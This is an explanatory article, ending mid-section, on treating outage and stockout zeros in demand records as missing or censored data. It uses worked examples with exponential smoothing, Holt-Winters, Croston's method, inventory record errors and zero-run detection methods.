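# Outage and stockout zeros in demand forecasting: treating them as missing or censored data

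## What can a zero in a demand record mean?

Demand forecasting estimates how much of something, such as bread, cash or electricity, people will want in a coming period, so that shops, banks and utilities can decide how much to stock, load or generate. Most forecasting methods use past records, which usually show what a till, meter or log registered rather than demand itself. The two figures agree on an ordinary day but differ when stock runs out, equipment fails or the doors stay shut. On many such days the record shows a zero, just as it does when everything worked and nobody wanted anything.

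*Demand* is what customers or users would have taken if supply had not been limited. *Recorded sales*, or the *reading*, are what the till, meter or log shows. A *stockout* is a period in which an item had no stock to sell, and an *outage* is a period in which equipment or a service could not deliver or record anything. A *true zero* comes from a period when supply was available but nobody bought or used anything. An *artificial zero* comes from an outage, stockout, closure or recording fault.

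The invented example below shows ten days of sales of one kind of cereal bar from a vending machine at the entrance of a sports shop.

| Day | Recorded sales | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | Ordinary day |
| Tuesday | 0 | Machine working, slot full, no buyers |
| Wednesday | 6 | The last of the six bars in the slot went at 5 pm |
| Thursday | 0 | Slot empty all day |
| Friday | 3 | Ordinary day after an early refill |
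| Saturday | 0 | Keypad dead all day |
| Sunday | 0 | Shop closed |
| Monday | 5 | Ordinary day |
| Tuesday | 0 | Four bars sold, but the data link to the log failed |
| Wednesday | 4 | Ordinary day |

A forecaster usually gets only the middle column: 4, 0, 6, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 4. The five zeros look the same, but only the one on the first Tuesday measures demand. On Thursday, customers may have found an empty slot. On Saturday, they may have pressed a dead keypad. On the second Tuesday, four people took bars that the log did not record. Sunday's zero is less of a problem because the owner knows the opening hours and needs no forecast for a day when the machine cannot sell. It would do harm if it were counted as evidence about Monday's demand.

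Even a simple average depends on what caused the zeros. The average over all ten days is 2.2 bars a day. Leaving out all the zeros gives 4.4, which is too high because a day without buyers is part of demand. Averaging the five positive readings and the one true zero gives 22/6, or about 3.7. That may still be low, because the machine held only six bars on Wednesday and sold them all.

Svetunkov and Sroginis (2025), in *Why do zeroes happen?*, list discontinued products and goods that never reached the shelf as causes of zeros, alongside stockouts, holiday closures and recording errors. Special forecasting methods exist for *intermittent demand*, in which true zeros occur at irregular intervals. The paper warns that applying such a method to a series full of stockouts would mean forecasting stockouts instead of demand. In *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine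 Learning* (2026), a study of medicine supplies to health facilities, the researchers removed every entry in which all quantities were zero, because the zeros were probably default values left in the form.

*Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a proposed design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, calls for separate status labels for closed outlets, incomplete data feeds and stockouts, so that a zero counts as an observation only when the outlet is open and reporting fully. Many records have no such labels. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that M5, Walmart and Favorita, three public datasets commonly used to test retail forecasts, do not mark stockouts. Distinguishing the different kinds of zero from the sales figures alone is a separate problem.

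### Recorded sales and available supply

One formula connects the reading to demand. Let D be demand in a period, C the supply available in that period and S the recorded sales. Then

S = min(D, C),

that is, recorded sales are the smaller of demand and available supply. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, and Chen, Jin and Qin (2026), in *The Data Debt of Stockouts*, both start from it. If a shop sells four units and has stock left, demand was four. If it sells four units from a stock of four, demand was four or more. If it had nothing to sell, the reading is zero whatever demand was.

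When exactly six customers come for six bars, all demand is met, but the record is the same as if twenty had come. Chen and colleagues therefore treat sales in every sell-out as a lower bound on demand. Kumar and Mouchtaki assume the seller also knows whether demand exceeded the stock, which a shop assistant might be able to note but an ordinary vending machine could not.

The failed data link on the second Tuesday fits the formula only if "supply" means what the machine could both deliver and log. By that definition, supply was zero even though the slot was full. Chen and colleagues similarly require anyone using stock figures to check that the number in the inventory system was the effective limit on what the log could show before treating it as C.

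Whether a stockout appears as a zero depends on the length of the recording period. Wang and colleagues describe a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 in the morning after selling 100 boxes, on a day when customers would have bought 200. A daily record shows 100. An hourly record shows exact sales for the hours before the stockout and zeros for the rest of the day. A weekly total shows only a dip, which they estimate is typically about 10% for a one-day stockout. Svetunkov and Sroginis call a stockout complete when it covers the whole period and partial when the item runs out midway. They consider only complete stockouts because sales figures alone do not always reveal partial ones.

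### Missing, censored and truncated values

A *missing value* is a period about whose demand the reading gives no information. Saturday's zero from the dead keypad is one.

A *censored value* is a reading that gives only a bound on the true value. If a bakery bakes 90 rolls and sells the last one at two in the afternoon, demand that day was at least 90. A day that begins with stock and ends with none is a *sold-out day*, and its sales are a lower bound on demand.

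*Truncation* removes values from the record altogether. Suppose a wholesaler's order file keeps only orders of ten cases or more, while smaller ones go through another channel. The file has no rows for the small orders, and an analyst who has only the file cannot tell how many there were. With censoring, the row exists and its number is a bound on the true value. The inventory literature uses these terms more loosely. Kumar and Mouchtaki, for instance, write that high demands are "systematically truncated", although their formula describes censoring.

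### Three reasons for a gap

Whether a forecaster may skip missing values depends on why they are missing. The usual classification goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin and has three classes, which Stef van Buuren explains in plain terms in the textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*.

Values are *missing completely at random* when every period has the same chance of going missing. A data link that drops out on one day in fifty, regardless of weekday, weather or trade, produces such gaps. The forecaster has fewer days to learn from, but the remaining days are a fair sample.

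Values are *missing at random* when the chance of being missing is the same only within groups defined by the observed data. Despite the name, the gaps can follow a strong pattern. Suppose a cash machine serves 40 customers on Mondays and 80 on every other day, and engineers take it offline every second Monday. Over two weeks, the 13 available readings average 1,000/13, or about 77, while true demand averages 1,040/14, or about 74. The error disappears if the forecaster averages each weekday separately, because demand on the recorded Monday is the same as on the missing one.

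Values are *missing not at random* when neither condition holds. The chance of a gap then depends on something outside the record, possibly the missing value itself. Van Buuren's example is a weighing scale that fails more often under heavier objects. In a shop, an unannounced coach party can empty a shelf, so the busy hours are the most likely to go missing. A gap whose occurrence depends on the demand it hides is an *informative gap*.

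Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, showed when an analyst may ignore the process that causes the gaps. Two conditions suffice for Bayesian methods and for likelihood methods, which judge each candidate description of demand by how probable it makes the data. The values must be missing at random, and the quantities that govern the gaps must be "distinct" from those that govern demand. Roughly, the second condition means that knowing how often the machine breaks down reveals nothing about how many people want to use it. Rubin showed that these are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always leads to correct conclusions.

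### Why a full outage carries no information

Suppose the bakery's oven fails before dawn and there are no rolls all day. Supply and the reading are both zero, so the formula implies only that demand was at least zero, which is true on any day at any bakery.

Suppose the bakery's owner thinks the street is either quiet, with demand reaching 90 on one day in ten, or busy, with demand reaching 90 on eight days in ten. Selling out at 90 is then eight times as probable if the street is busy, so an owner who began with even odds should now hold odds of eight to one for "busy". The zero from the day the oven broke leaves the odds unchanged, because it shows only that demand was at least zero, which is true every day on either kind of street.

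A full-day outage is formally a censored value with a lower bound of zero. Demand can't be negative, so that bound adds no information and the forecaster can treat the day as missing. Deleting the sold-out day would discard evidence of strong demand, and recording its demand as exactly 90 would ignore the possibility that it was higher. An outage of a few hours gives a weak lower bound. If the oven fails at noon after 35 sales, demand for the day was at least 35.

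All this assumes that the oven's failure had nothing to do with how many people wanted rolls.

### When the gap depends on demand

For equipment faults the assumption is often reasonable. For stockouts it is doubtful, because shelves tend to empty when demand is high. In the vending machine's record, Thursday's slot was empty because of Wednesday's sales. If Wednesday's six buyers were a coincidence, the demand hidden on Thursday was like that of any other Thursday. If they came because of a tournament that ran all week, Thursday was probably busy too, and a forecaster who marks it as missing drops a busy day and keeps the quieter ones. Thursday's zero still gives no bound on demand, but the fact that the slot was empty may carry information about it. The tendency of one day's demand to resemble the next day's is called serial correlation. *Predicting Demand from Sales Data in the Presence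 of Stockouts* identifies it as one of three factors that determine the forecasting error stockouts cause, along with how often stockouts happen and how variable demand is relative to its average.

Wang and colleagues measured stockouts in hourly data from 898 stores in 18 Chinese cities. Fewer than 2% of items were out of stock after restocking at 6 am, but 26% were by 8 pm. Stockouts were also more common with deeper discounts and rain. The researchers class the resulting gaps as missing not at random. But their data include the time of day, discount and rainfall, and gaps that depended only on these would count as missing at random for a forecaster who accounted for them. Their better argument is that demand surges themselves use up the stock, and the data don't record the rest of the surge after the stock runs out.

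Days with little or no stock can also be quieter than average. Chen and colleagues note that a manager may stock more when a private, unrecorded forecast predicts a busy day. Ignoring those low-stock days then makes demand look too high.

In their example, daily demand for an item is either zero or one. The log shows a true zero on 20% of days, a sale on 20%, and no stock on the remaining 60%. If the days without stock resemble the others, the probability of zero demand is one half. If the odds of zero demand on those hidden days can be up to eleven times higher or lower than on the visible ones, then between 1 in 12 and 11 in 12 of the hidden days had no buyer. The overall probability of zero demand is then anywhere from 25% to 75%. Chen and colleagues set costs of 0.30 for placing an order, 0.20 for a leftover unit and 0.80 for a lost sale. At 25%, ordering has the lower expected cost (0.35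 against 0.60), but at 75%, not ordering does (0.20 against 0.45). More days of the same log would not show which choice is cheaper, since the example already assumes that the frequencies are exact. The factor of eleven is only an illustration. A realistic one has to come from knowledge of how the manager stocked, or from days with enough stock to show demand in full.

Many analysts accept the risk. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* trains its forecasts only on periods without a stockout, calls this a standard strategy, and acknowledges that the periods and facilities with stockouts may differ systematically from the rest.

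Stockouts can also distort nonzero sales records, because some customers who find one product sold out buy another instead. In *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability*, Conlon and Mortimer (2008) used a wireless system that tracked the contents of 54 vending machines every four hours, and warned that ignoring changes in availability may distort demand estimates. *Estimation of Consumer Demand with Stock-Out Based Substitution* examined six drink brands in vending machines in a midwestern US city and found that estimates from raw sales were biased even for brands that rarely ran out.

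### Exponential smoothing and the choice of treatment

A forecasting method has to do something with each of these readings, and simple exponential smoothing shows the choice most plainly. It keeps one running estimate, the *level*, and uses it as the forecast for the next period. After each period it corrects the level by a fixed share of the latest error:

new level = old level + α × (reading − old level).

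The share α, a number between 0 and 1, is the *smoothing weight*. With a level of 80, a reading of 90 and a weight of 0.2, the new level is 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 82. Older readings count for less. The latest counts for 0.2 of the level, the one before it for 0.16, and the one before that for 0.128. *A Novel Theoretical Framework for Exponential Smoothing* (2024) credits Brown with formally defining the method in 1956. According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), it is adequate for series with no clear trend or seasonal pattern.

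The formula has no term for supply, so the forecaster must decide how to treat the reading on the day of an outage or a sell-out. The simplest option is to treat the recorded number as demand. The forecaster can instead mark the day as missing, so that the level carries over unchanged. The equivalent for models that learn by reducing their error over many days is *masking*, which leaves the marked days out of that error. A flag keeps the reading but adds an input, 1 on affected days and 0 on others, from which a model can estimate the effect of the outage separately. *Imputation* replaces the missing or censored value with an estimate of what demand would have been. The forecaster can also keep a sold-out day's 90 as a lower bound and fit a model of censored demand, using a likelihood with different terms for "at least 90" and "exactly 90".

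## What do outage zeros do to the forecast if they are left in?

Suppose customers want 100 units of a product every day, and the shop forecasts demand using simple exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3. The level has settled at 100. A power failure then stops all sales from Monday through Friday, and the log shows five zeros.

If the forecaster counts those zeros as demand, each one multiplies the level by 0.7. The first lowers it from 100 to 100 + 0.3 × (0 − 100) = 70, and the next four lower it to 49, 34.3, 24.0 and 16.8. The forecast for Saturday is then 17 units, although customers want 100.

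Each normal day then removes 30% of the remaining shortfall, so after h normal days the forecast is 83.2 × 0.7^h too low. The shortfall is 58 units after one normal day, 20 after four and just under 5 after eight. The daily shortfalls add up to 83.2/0.3, or about 277 units. Recovery takes longer if the shop stocks only the 17 units in the forecast, because it can't sell 100.

A smaller weight makes the forecast fall less and recover more slowly. A plain average of the last 28 days falls to 2,300/28, or about 82, and stays there for 23 normal days, because each new reading of 100 replaces an old reading of 100. The average starts to rise when the zeros begin to leave the window.

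| Normal days since the outage | Forecast, weight 0.3 | Forecast, weight 0.1 | Forecast, 28-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 59 | 82 |
| 5 | 86 | 76 | 82 |
| 10 | 98 | 86 | 82 |
| 20 | 100 | 95 | 82 |
| 28 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Total shortfall after the outage | 277 | 410 | 464 |

All these forecasts are weighted averages of past readings, with weights that add up to 1. Each reading gets every weight in turn as it ages, so a zero in place of 100 lowers the sum of all later forecasts by 100 units. Five zeros lower it by 500, whichever method the shop uses. With a weight of 0.3, the forecasts for the outage days, when nobody could buy, account for 223 of those units. Slower methods put more of the error into the forecasts for the days after the outage, when customers can buy again. *Solving Convex Quadratic Optimization with Indicators Over Structured Graphs* (2026), which uses traffic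 to a cloud server as its example, treats a trade-off of this kind as inherent in simple exponential smoothing and adds a correction for outliers.

### Weekdays and trends

Many shops sell more on some weekdays than on others. The Holt-Winters method allows for this by multiplying the level by a factor for each weekday. After each Monday, it moves Monday's factor part of the way towards that day's ratio of sales to level. In this example, all the factors start at 1 and their weight is also 0.3.

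A one-day outage on a Monday cuts Monday's factor to 0.7. By the next Monday the level is back to 96.5, but the forecast is 0.7 × 96.5, or about 68. The model updates the level every day but updates Monday's factor only once a week, so Monday forecasts stay low for weeks.

The five-day outage eventually nearly doubles the forecast, although zeros should only lower it. The outage cuts all five weekday factors to 0.7 and takes the level to 16.8. On Saturday the shop sells 100 again, which lifts the level to 42. Saturday's ratio of sales to level is then 2.4, and its factor rises to 1.42. In the following week the method divides each weekday's sales of 100 by a factor of 0.7, gets 143, and pushes the level up to 129 by Friday. The forecast for that second Saturday is 129 × 1.42, or 183.

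Zeros left in hourly records can also distort the pattern within a day. At the 8 pm stockout rate that Wang and colleagues measured, a raw hourly average underestimates evening demand by about a quarter if the out-of-stock items would have sold like the rest.

Holt's method adds a trend, a running estimate of the daily change in the level. In the running example, with a weight of 0.1 for the trend, the level is 6.4 and the trend is −7.2 units a day when the outage ends. The forecast is −0.8 for Saturday and −44 for the Friday after that. Once sales return, the forecast becomes too high because the method counts the recovery as growth. After ten normal days the trend is +2.5 a day, and the forecast for four weeks ahead is 170, although demand has stayed at 100 throughout.

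### Sporadic demand

Croston's method (1972) forecasts intermittent demand. As Svetunkov and Sroginis explain, it applies exponential smoothing separately to the size of each purchase and to the interval between purchases. The forecast is the smoothed size divided by the smoothed interval. Both estimates change only when a sale occurs, so in the running example the forecast stays at 100 throughout the outage and is correct for Saturday. Saturday's sale then ends a six-day interval, which raises the smoothed interval from 1 to 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. The forecast for Sunday drops by 60%, to 40, even though Saturday's sales were a normal 100 units.

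Croston's method is meant for products that sell intermittently, such as spare parts, and outage zeros lower its forecasts for them too. If a workshop buys four units of a part every fourth day, the forecast is one a day. A 12-day outage lengthens one interval between sales to 16 days, which raises the smoothed interval to 7.6 days and lowers the forecast to 0.53 a day. A later variant smooths the probability of a sale in each period instead of the interval. That probability falls during the outage, and in the running example the forecast is again 16.8.

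Leaving the zeros in may also lead the forecaster to choose the wrong method. Svetunkov and Sroginis report that some practitioners switch to intermittent methods once 10%, 15% or 20% of readings are zero, and they find no theoretical basis for these cut-offs. Five outage zeros in 28 days make 18%, enough to pass the first two. *Forecasting with missing data and stockouts*, a worked example from the planning software frePPLe, compares two items with identical sales histories that include a stockout. The forecast falls significantly for the item whose zeros are left in, and according to frePPLe the zeros may also have skewed the automatic choice of method. The forecast for the other item, whose stockout periods are marked as having no data, is not distorted in this way.

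### Models that use many past readings as inputs

Machine-learning forecasts usually take several past readings, or *lags*, as inputs, such as yesterday's sales, sales on the same weekday last week and a recent average. Each zero therefore affects several later forecasts. For example, a simple model might add 0.4 × yesterday's sales, 0.3 × sales seven days ago and 0.3 × the 28-day average. After the five-day outage, it forecasts 55 for Saturday because Friday's sales were zero. The forecast rises to 95 on Sunday, then falls to 65 from Monday to Friday because sales seven days earlier were zero. A model with a 52-week lag will use the zeros as inputs again next year.

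The zeros also harm training, because the model fits its weights to days when sales stopped for no reason visible in the inputs, and to days when they jumped back to 100. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes the winning entry in the VN2 competition, which combined retail forecasts with ordering decisions. According to the paper, out-of-stock weeks were removed from the sales series before any of these inputs were computed.

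Many large pretrained models subtract the average of the recent history before forecasting and add it back afterwards. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) traces part of the low bias of one such model to an average dominated by zeros. Changing this centring step cut the bias from −2.52 to −0.10 and raised the estimated share of demand that stock would cover from 0.775 to 0.920, but the average scaled error rose from 0.831 to 0.948. The zeros in that test were true zeros from intermittent demand, but outage zeros enter the average in the same way.

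Several 2026 experiments damage the input history on purpose and score the forecasts against the undamaged future. *Structured Latent Space Modeling over Multi-Scale Temporal Patches* (2026) comes closest to the running example because it replaces whole blocks of a neural network's input with zeros to imitate sensor outages. Training on data with the same share of zeroed blocks, rather than on clean data, prevented much of the loss in accuracy. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on six datasets with four kinds of fault, including runs of lost samples around a change in the series. Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, and the one with the second-lowest clean error became the worst of all. The pretrained models were the most accurate on clean data and the least robust. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann,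 Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in the pretrained model Chronos-2 on two of four datasets, with faults that included stuck sensors and gaps of up to half the input. These experiments use sensor readings with artificial faults, so they give little evidence of how much damage to expect in shop forecasts, but they do show that a model can score well on clean history and still forecast poorly from faulty history.

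### Old zeros and recent zeros

Statisticians studied this problem long before neural networks, mostly with ARIMA models, which forecast from a weighted combination of past readings and past errors. The largest weights fall on readings near the *forecast origin*, the last reading before the forecast, so outliers there can severely affect the result, according to *Forecasting*. An *additive outlier* is a single wrong reading that leaves later values unchanged. A one-day outage produces one if customers don't make up their missed purchases later.

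Ledolter (1989), in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, separated the harm into the outlier's direct carryover into the forecast and the bias it causes in the estimated coefficients. Both effects were rather small unless the outlier was close to the forecast origin. Similarly, in the running example, a zero yesterday lowers today's forecast by 30 units, while the same zero ten days earlier lowers it by 0.8.

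Ledolter found that the width of the prediction interval, the range meant to contain the next reading with a given probability, was quite sensitive to outliers even when the forecast itself was not. Outliers widen the interval because they inflate the estimate of how noisy the series is.

Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, put numbers on both effects. They simulated 500 series of 100 readings in which each reading kept 0.6 of the previous one's distance from the average, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. One outlier of five standard deviations, at reading 40, gave these average estimates:

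| | True value | Outlier ignored | Outlier's place and type known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share carried over from the previous reading | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.00 | 1.29 | 0.95 |

If the zeros are left in, the forecast after a reading two units above average would be 0.98 units above average instead of 1.16. That difference hardly matters, but the interval would be 36% wider.

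An outage of several days affects the forecast differently from one bad reading, because consecutive low readings resemble a series with a long memory. Two adjacent outliers of three and four standard deviations left Chen and Liu's carry-over estimate almost unchanged at 0.56. Five zeros in a row can cause a bias in the opposite direction from that of a single bad reading. Suppose demand in the running example varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and software chooses the smoothing weight that minimises the squared errors over 100 days. Without the outage, the best weight is close to 0 because the level never changes. With the five zeros, it is about 0.7, because a forecast that drops to zero at once makes only two large errors, one when the outage begins and one when it ends. The shop's forecast then follows random rises and falls in demand long after the power is back.

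Leaving the zeros in also distorts the prediction interval, even if the weight stays at 0.3. After 95 ordinary days and the five-day outage, the estimated typical one-day error rises from 11 units to 17. The 95% interval for Saturday runs from about −17 to 51, which is too wide and still misses demand by a long way. Once the record also contains the errors from the recovery, the forecast is nearly right again, but the interval is about 41 units either side instead of 21. *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (2020) found that intervals built by resampling past errors were also too wide when the training data contained additive outliers, generally covering 98% or more of future values. A shop that sets its safety stock from such an interval will hold too much for as long as the outage remains in the record.

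In *Outliers in Time Series*, Burman and Otto (1988) fitted ARIMA models to 60 monthly series from the US Census Bureau, where outliers had causes such as dock strikes and exceptional cold. Adjusting for the outliers left forecast errors the same or smaller in 30 of the 45 series that had them, and made errors more than 1% larger in eight. So old outliers often did little harm, but Burman and Otto thought it unlikely that a forecaster could safely ignore any in the latest year.

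Boug, Hungnes and Kurita (2024), in *Getting Back on Track*, show that when a record ends in a run of bad readings, the next forecast from a model with one lag is off, on average, by the last reading's error times the share of it that the model carries forward. They tested this on Norwegian household consumption after the pandemic, with nine extreme quarters. When the record ended on the last extreme quarter, correcting the extremes barely helped (the typical error, in logarithms, was 0.055 with correction and 0.057 without). With one normal quarter added, the corrected model's error fell to 0.049 and the uncorrected model's rose to 0.083. However, the replacement values grow less certain as the run gets longer. After a long run of mild outliers the uncorrected forecast can be more precise, but five zeros against a demand of 100 are not mild. Trivez (1995), in *Level shifts, temporary changes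 and forecasting*, also found that disturbances lasting several periods considerably worsen forecasts if left untreated.

### The catch-up spike

So far we have assumed that every sale missed during the outage week was lost, but customers can postpone some purchases. Someone who finds the bakery closed buys breakfast elsewhere, while someone who needs a printer cartridge may come back on Saturday. Suppose customers postpone 40% of the 500 units they could not buy. Recorded sales on Saturday are then 300 units, of which 100 are Saturday's usual demand and 200 are postponed from the week.

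Those 200 units belong to the outage days, since that is when customers would have taken them. The reading overstates Saturday's demand, which the formula S = min(D, C) does not allow for because it treats each day separately. The forecast for Sunday now depends on two decisions:

| | Saturday's 300 kept | Saturday's 300 set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Five zeros kept | 102 | 17 |
| Five zeros marked as missing | 160 | 100 |

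Leaving everything in gives almost the right forecast, but only by luck, because the result depends on how many purchases were postponed. The forecast would be 72 if 20% of them were postponed and 192 if all of them were. Marking the outage as missing but keeping the spike in sales after it is worrying because it gives a forecast of 160, which is worse than leaving all the data in. The excess in that forecast shrinks by 30% a day and adds up to 200 units, exactly the postponed amount. Anyone who removes the zeros should therefore also check the days just after the outage.

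The one good case for keeping both the zeros and the spike is when customers postpone all their purchases. Saturday's reading is then 600, and the six days from Monday to Saturday average 100. A 28-day average that contains the whole episode is exactly right, and it becomes wrong only when the zeros leave the window before the spike does.

Saturday's high reading could also be the start of a lasting rise, perhaps because a competitor has closed. Chen and Liu prove that the figures cannot settle this on the day, because the estimated effect of an outlier at the last reading in a series is identical whether it is a one-off, a temporary change or a permanent shift. In a companion paper on outliers near the forecast origin, *Forecasting time series with outliers* (1993), they take this lack of information as a reason to combine statistical forecasts with judgment. Here the judgment is easy because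 the shop has just been shut for five days. Setting Saturday aside loses one day of evidence if the rise is real, and Sunday's reading will start to show it, whereas keeping a spike that was only a backlog adds 200 units of excess forecast.

Other customers buy a different product instead of waiting or giving up, so the spike appears in that product's record during the gap. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* (2026) models this with a single number that sets how much of a sold-out product's demand moves to the products still on the shelf, from none to all of it. Only sales after the stockout provide information about that number. Suppose one product is out for five days while the rest of the shop stays open, and 60 of its 100 daily buyers switch to a neighbour that normally sells 200. The neighbour's estimated level climbs to 250, so its forecast is 50 units too high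 on the day the missing product returns, even though its own record contains no zeros.

A spike that the forecaster has set aside is still worth recording, because the shop will need about 300 units on the shelf on the first morning after the next five-day outage. A forecast of ordinary demand will not include the extra 200.

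## How can an outage zero be told from a day without buyers?

A forecaster can correct for artificial zeros only after identifying them. The best evidence comes from outside the product's own sales figures. Opening hours show which zeros come from a closed shop. If every product in the shop shows zero on the same day, the cause is probably a closure or a broken data link, while a single zero among normal sales suggests that the product was unavailable or had no buyers. A maintenance log shows when a machine was down, but it may date the fault from the first complaint. If a keypad fails on Friday evening and nobody reports it until noon on Saturday, Saturday morning's zeros will look like a lack of buyers.

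### Stock records and their errors

For a single product, the obvious evidence is the stock record, the system's running total of deliveries minus sales and any losses that staff enter. Theft, misplaced boxes and unrecorded breakages make this total differ from the shop's actual stock.

Rekik, Syntetos and Glock (2019), in *Inventory Inaccuracy in Retailing*, counted a stock record as wrong if it differed from the physical count by even one unit. By that standard, 59.54% of audited items at seven European retailers had wrong records, from 6% at one fashion chain to 73% at one grocer. In July 2026 ECR Retail Loss, an industry group that commissions research on stock losses, announced a study by the same three professors of more than 1.3 million stock audits at six grocery retailers. According to the press release, ResponseSource's *60% of all retail stock records are wrong, shows new research*,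 around 60% of stock records in retail are wrong. The release does not define a wrong record, and an ECR Retail Loss event page, *Improving Inventory Record Accuracy*, credits the 60% to the group's 2019 research. An older American study, DeHoratius and Raman's *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008), found 65% of nearly 370,000 records wrong at a single retailer. Some retailers ignore differences of one unit or one percent, and Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025), in *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*, found little consensus among retailers on an acceptable measure.

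Most of these errors do not matter for telling zeros apart. If the record shows 40 units and the true stock is 37, customers can still buy the product. The harmful error is what retailers call *phantom inventory*, a positive record for a product that has run out, because it makes an artificial zero look like a true one. In the 2019 study, 32% of items had less stock than the record showed and 27% had more. ECR Retail Loss' *Fix Broken Inventory Records to Grow Sales by 11%*, a follow-up at 11 stores of a UK grocer, put the median error at four units where the record was too high. So a record of 30 is fair evidence that the shop had the product, but a record of 3 is weak evidence.

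Phantom inventory also tends to last. The system reorders when recorded stock falls to a set point, but the record stops falling once there is nothing to sell. At one retailer, Rekik and colleagues arranged 12 stock counts over about 14 weeks. Around 15% of items had no physical stock at a count and no sales in the following week, and 8.8% stayed out of stock and unsold throughout. A forecaster with only the sales and stock files would mistake those 14 weeks for a collapse in demand. In another part of the study, some stores corrected their records halfway through and similar stores did not. Sales at the corrected stores were then about 6% higher on average, which suggests that empty shelves had been holding sales below demand.

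Even a correct stock record can be misleading, since it usually covers the whole store. If there are ten units in the back room and none on the shelf, the record shows ten units.

The 2026 study proposes a machine-learning model that predicts which inventory records are wrong, so that staff can check those items first. Cardiff University (2026), where one of the study's professors works, reports that the model flagged more than 80% of phantom inventory and detected about 19% more errors than leading conventional methods when tested on later data not used in its development. These checks help a shop restock its shelves, but they cannot show whether a shelf was empty on an earlier day with no sales.

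### Runs of zeros

Without reliable stock records, the forecaster has to judge from the sales pattern. If a product sells on 80% of days and each day is independent of the others, the probability of five zeros in a row is 0.2^5, or 1 in 3,125. If it sells on 20% of days, the probability is 0.8^5, or about 1 in 3.

These probabilities assume that nothing was wrong, so they can't by themselves give the chance that a run of zeros is natural. A shop with 10,000 products that each sell on 80% of days should expect about 2,800 runs of five or more zeros by chance over three years. The probability that a given run is one of these also depends on how common stockouts are.

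Chuang (2017), in *Fixing shelf out-of-stock with signals in point-of-sale data*, builds this into a formula. Let p be the probability of a day without a sale when the shelf is full, and w the probability that the shelf empties on any given day and stays empty until somebody checks. Write q for (1 − w) × p. After a run of z zeros, there are two explanations to compare:

- the shelf emptied at some point in the run, with weight w × (1 + q + q² + … + q^(z−1));
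- the shelf never emptied and nobody bought anything, with weight q^z.

The formula also multiplies each weight by the manager's prior estimate of how likely that explanation is. If the manager considers both explanations equally likely beforehand and w is 1%, five zeros give a 98% probability of an empty shelf for the product that sells on 80% of days, but only 10% for the product that sells on 20% of days. For the second product, the probability reaches 83% after 20 zeros.

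### Detection from the intervals between sales

Svetunkov and Sroginis apply similar reasoning to a whole sales history. Their method measures the interval from each sale to the next, so five zeros between two sales make an interval of six days. It smooths these intervals over time, because a product may sell less often as it ages, and estimates the probability of a sale at each time as one divided by the smoothed interval. If sales occur independently with probability p, the number of zeros between them follows a *geometric distribution*, in which a gap of at least k zeros has probability (1 − p)^k. The method flags any gap that exceeds a chosen cut-off in this distribution, and the simplest treatment is to remove the flagged zeros.

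With a 99.9% cut-off, the method flags gaps of five or more zeros for a product that sells on 80% of days, and gaps of 31 or more for one that sells on 20% of days.

The method can fail badly when days are not independent. Suppose people buy a product only on Saturdays and Sundays, and one weekend is lost to a stockout. The loss is obvious from the calendar, but the method treats it as 12 zeros in a row for a product that sells on two days in seven. Such a run has a probability of 1.8%, too high to count as an anomaly even with a cut-off at 99%. Zeros at the end of the record matter most for the next forecast, but they are also hard to classify because no later sale closes the interval. Svetunkov and Sroginis note that they could mean a recent stockout or a product that the shop no longer sells.

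The method was tested on simulated data, in which natural intervals were drawn from a geometric distribution and some were replaced with artificially long ones. The score in the table measures how well the method separated the two. It is the area under the curve of true against false detections, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

| What varied | Range | Scores, from the low end of the range to the high end |
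|---|---|---|
| Length of the artificial gap | 3 to 10 periods | 0.966, 0.973, 0.976, 0.972 |
| Number of artificial gaps | 1 to 10 | 0.996, 0.977, 0.973, 0.975, 0.969 |
| Probability of a sale | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.473, 0.748, 0.909, 0.964, 0.981 |
| Length of the record | 30 to 1,000 periods | 0.894, 0.949, 0.973, 0.994, 0.996 |

The default settings were a record of 100 periods, a 0.8 probability of a sale and artificial gaps of five periods. The probability of a sale matters far more than anything else in the table. The score of 0.473 is slightly worse than guessing because a product that sells in one period out of ten has natural gaps of nine zeros on average. An artificial gap of five is therefore shorter than most of the natural ones.

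Svetunkov and Sroginis acknowledge that they simulated the easiest case, in which true zeros followed the distribution that the method assumes. In a second simulation, one type of series had a drifting level of demand that sometimes fell to zero. The method often flagged true zeros in these series as stockouts, even with 1,000 observations, probably because drifting demand produces true zeros in clusters.

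They then applied the method to 342 weeks of sales of about 31,000 products from three shops and forecast the last two weeks. The retailer supplied no stock data, so the only test of the flags was whether they improved the forecasts. A machine-learning model (LightGBM) with the flags, and with a sales level smoothed without the flagged weeks, had an average scaled error of 0.925, 3% lower than the 0.954 of the version that ignored stockouts. The gain was under 1% for a regression and for simple smoothing, and their median errors were slightly worse with the flags. When the versions were ranked product by product, those with flags still ranked better for all three methods. Forecasting the probability of a sale and its size separately gave a much larger gain, reducing the error to 0.665 with LightGBM. I therefore read the experiment as weak support for the flags and stronger support for the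 separate forecasts.

### Hidden Markov models

The interval method classifies a whole gap as either natural or artificial, whereas a *hidden Markov model* treats each day separately. It assumes that on any day the product is in one of a few unrecorded states, such as "in stock" and "out of stock", with set probabilities of moving between them overnight. Sales vary with demand and are sometimes zero when the product is in stock, but they are always zero when it is out of stock.

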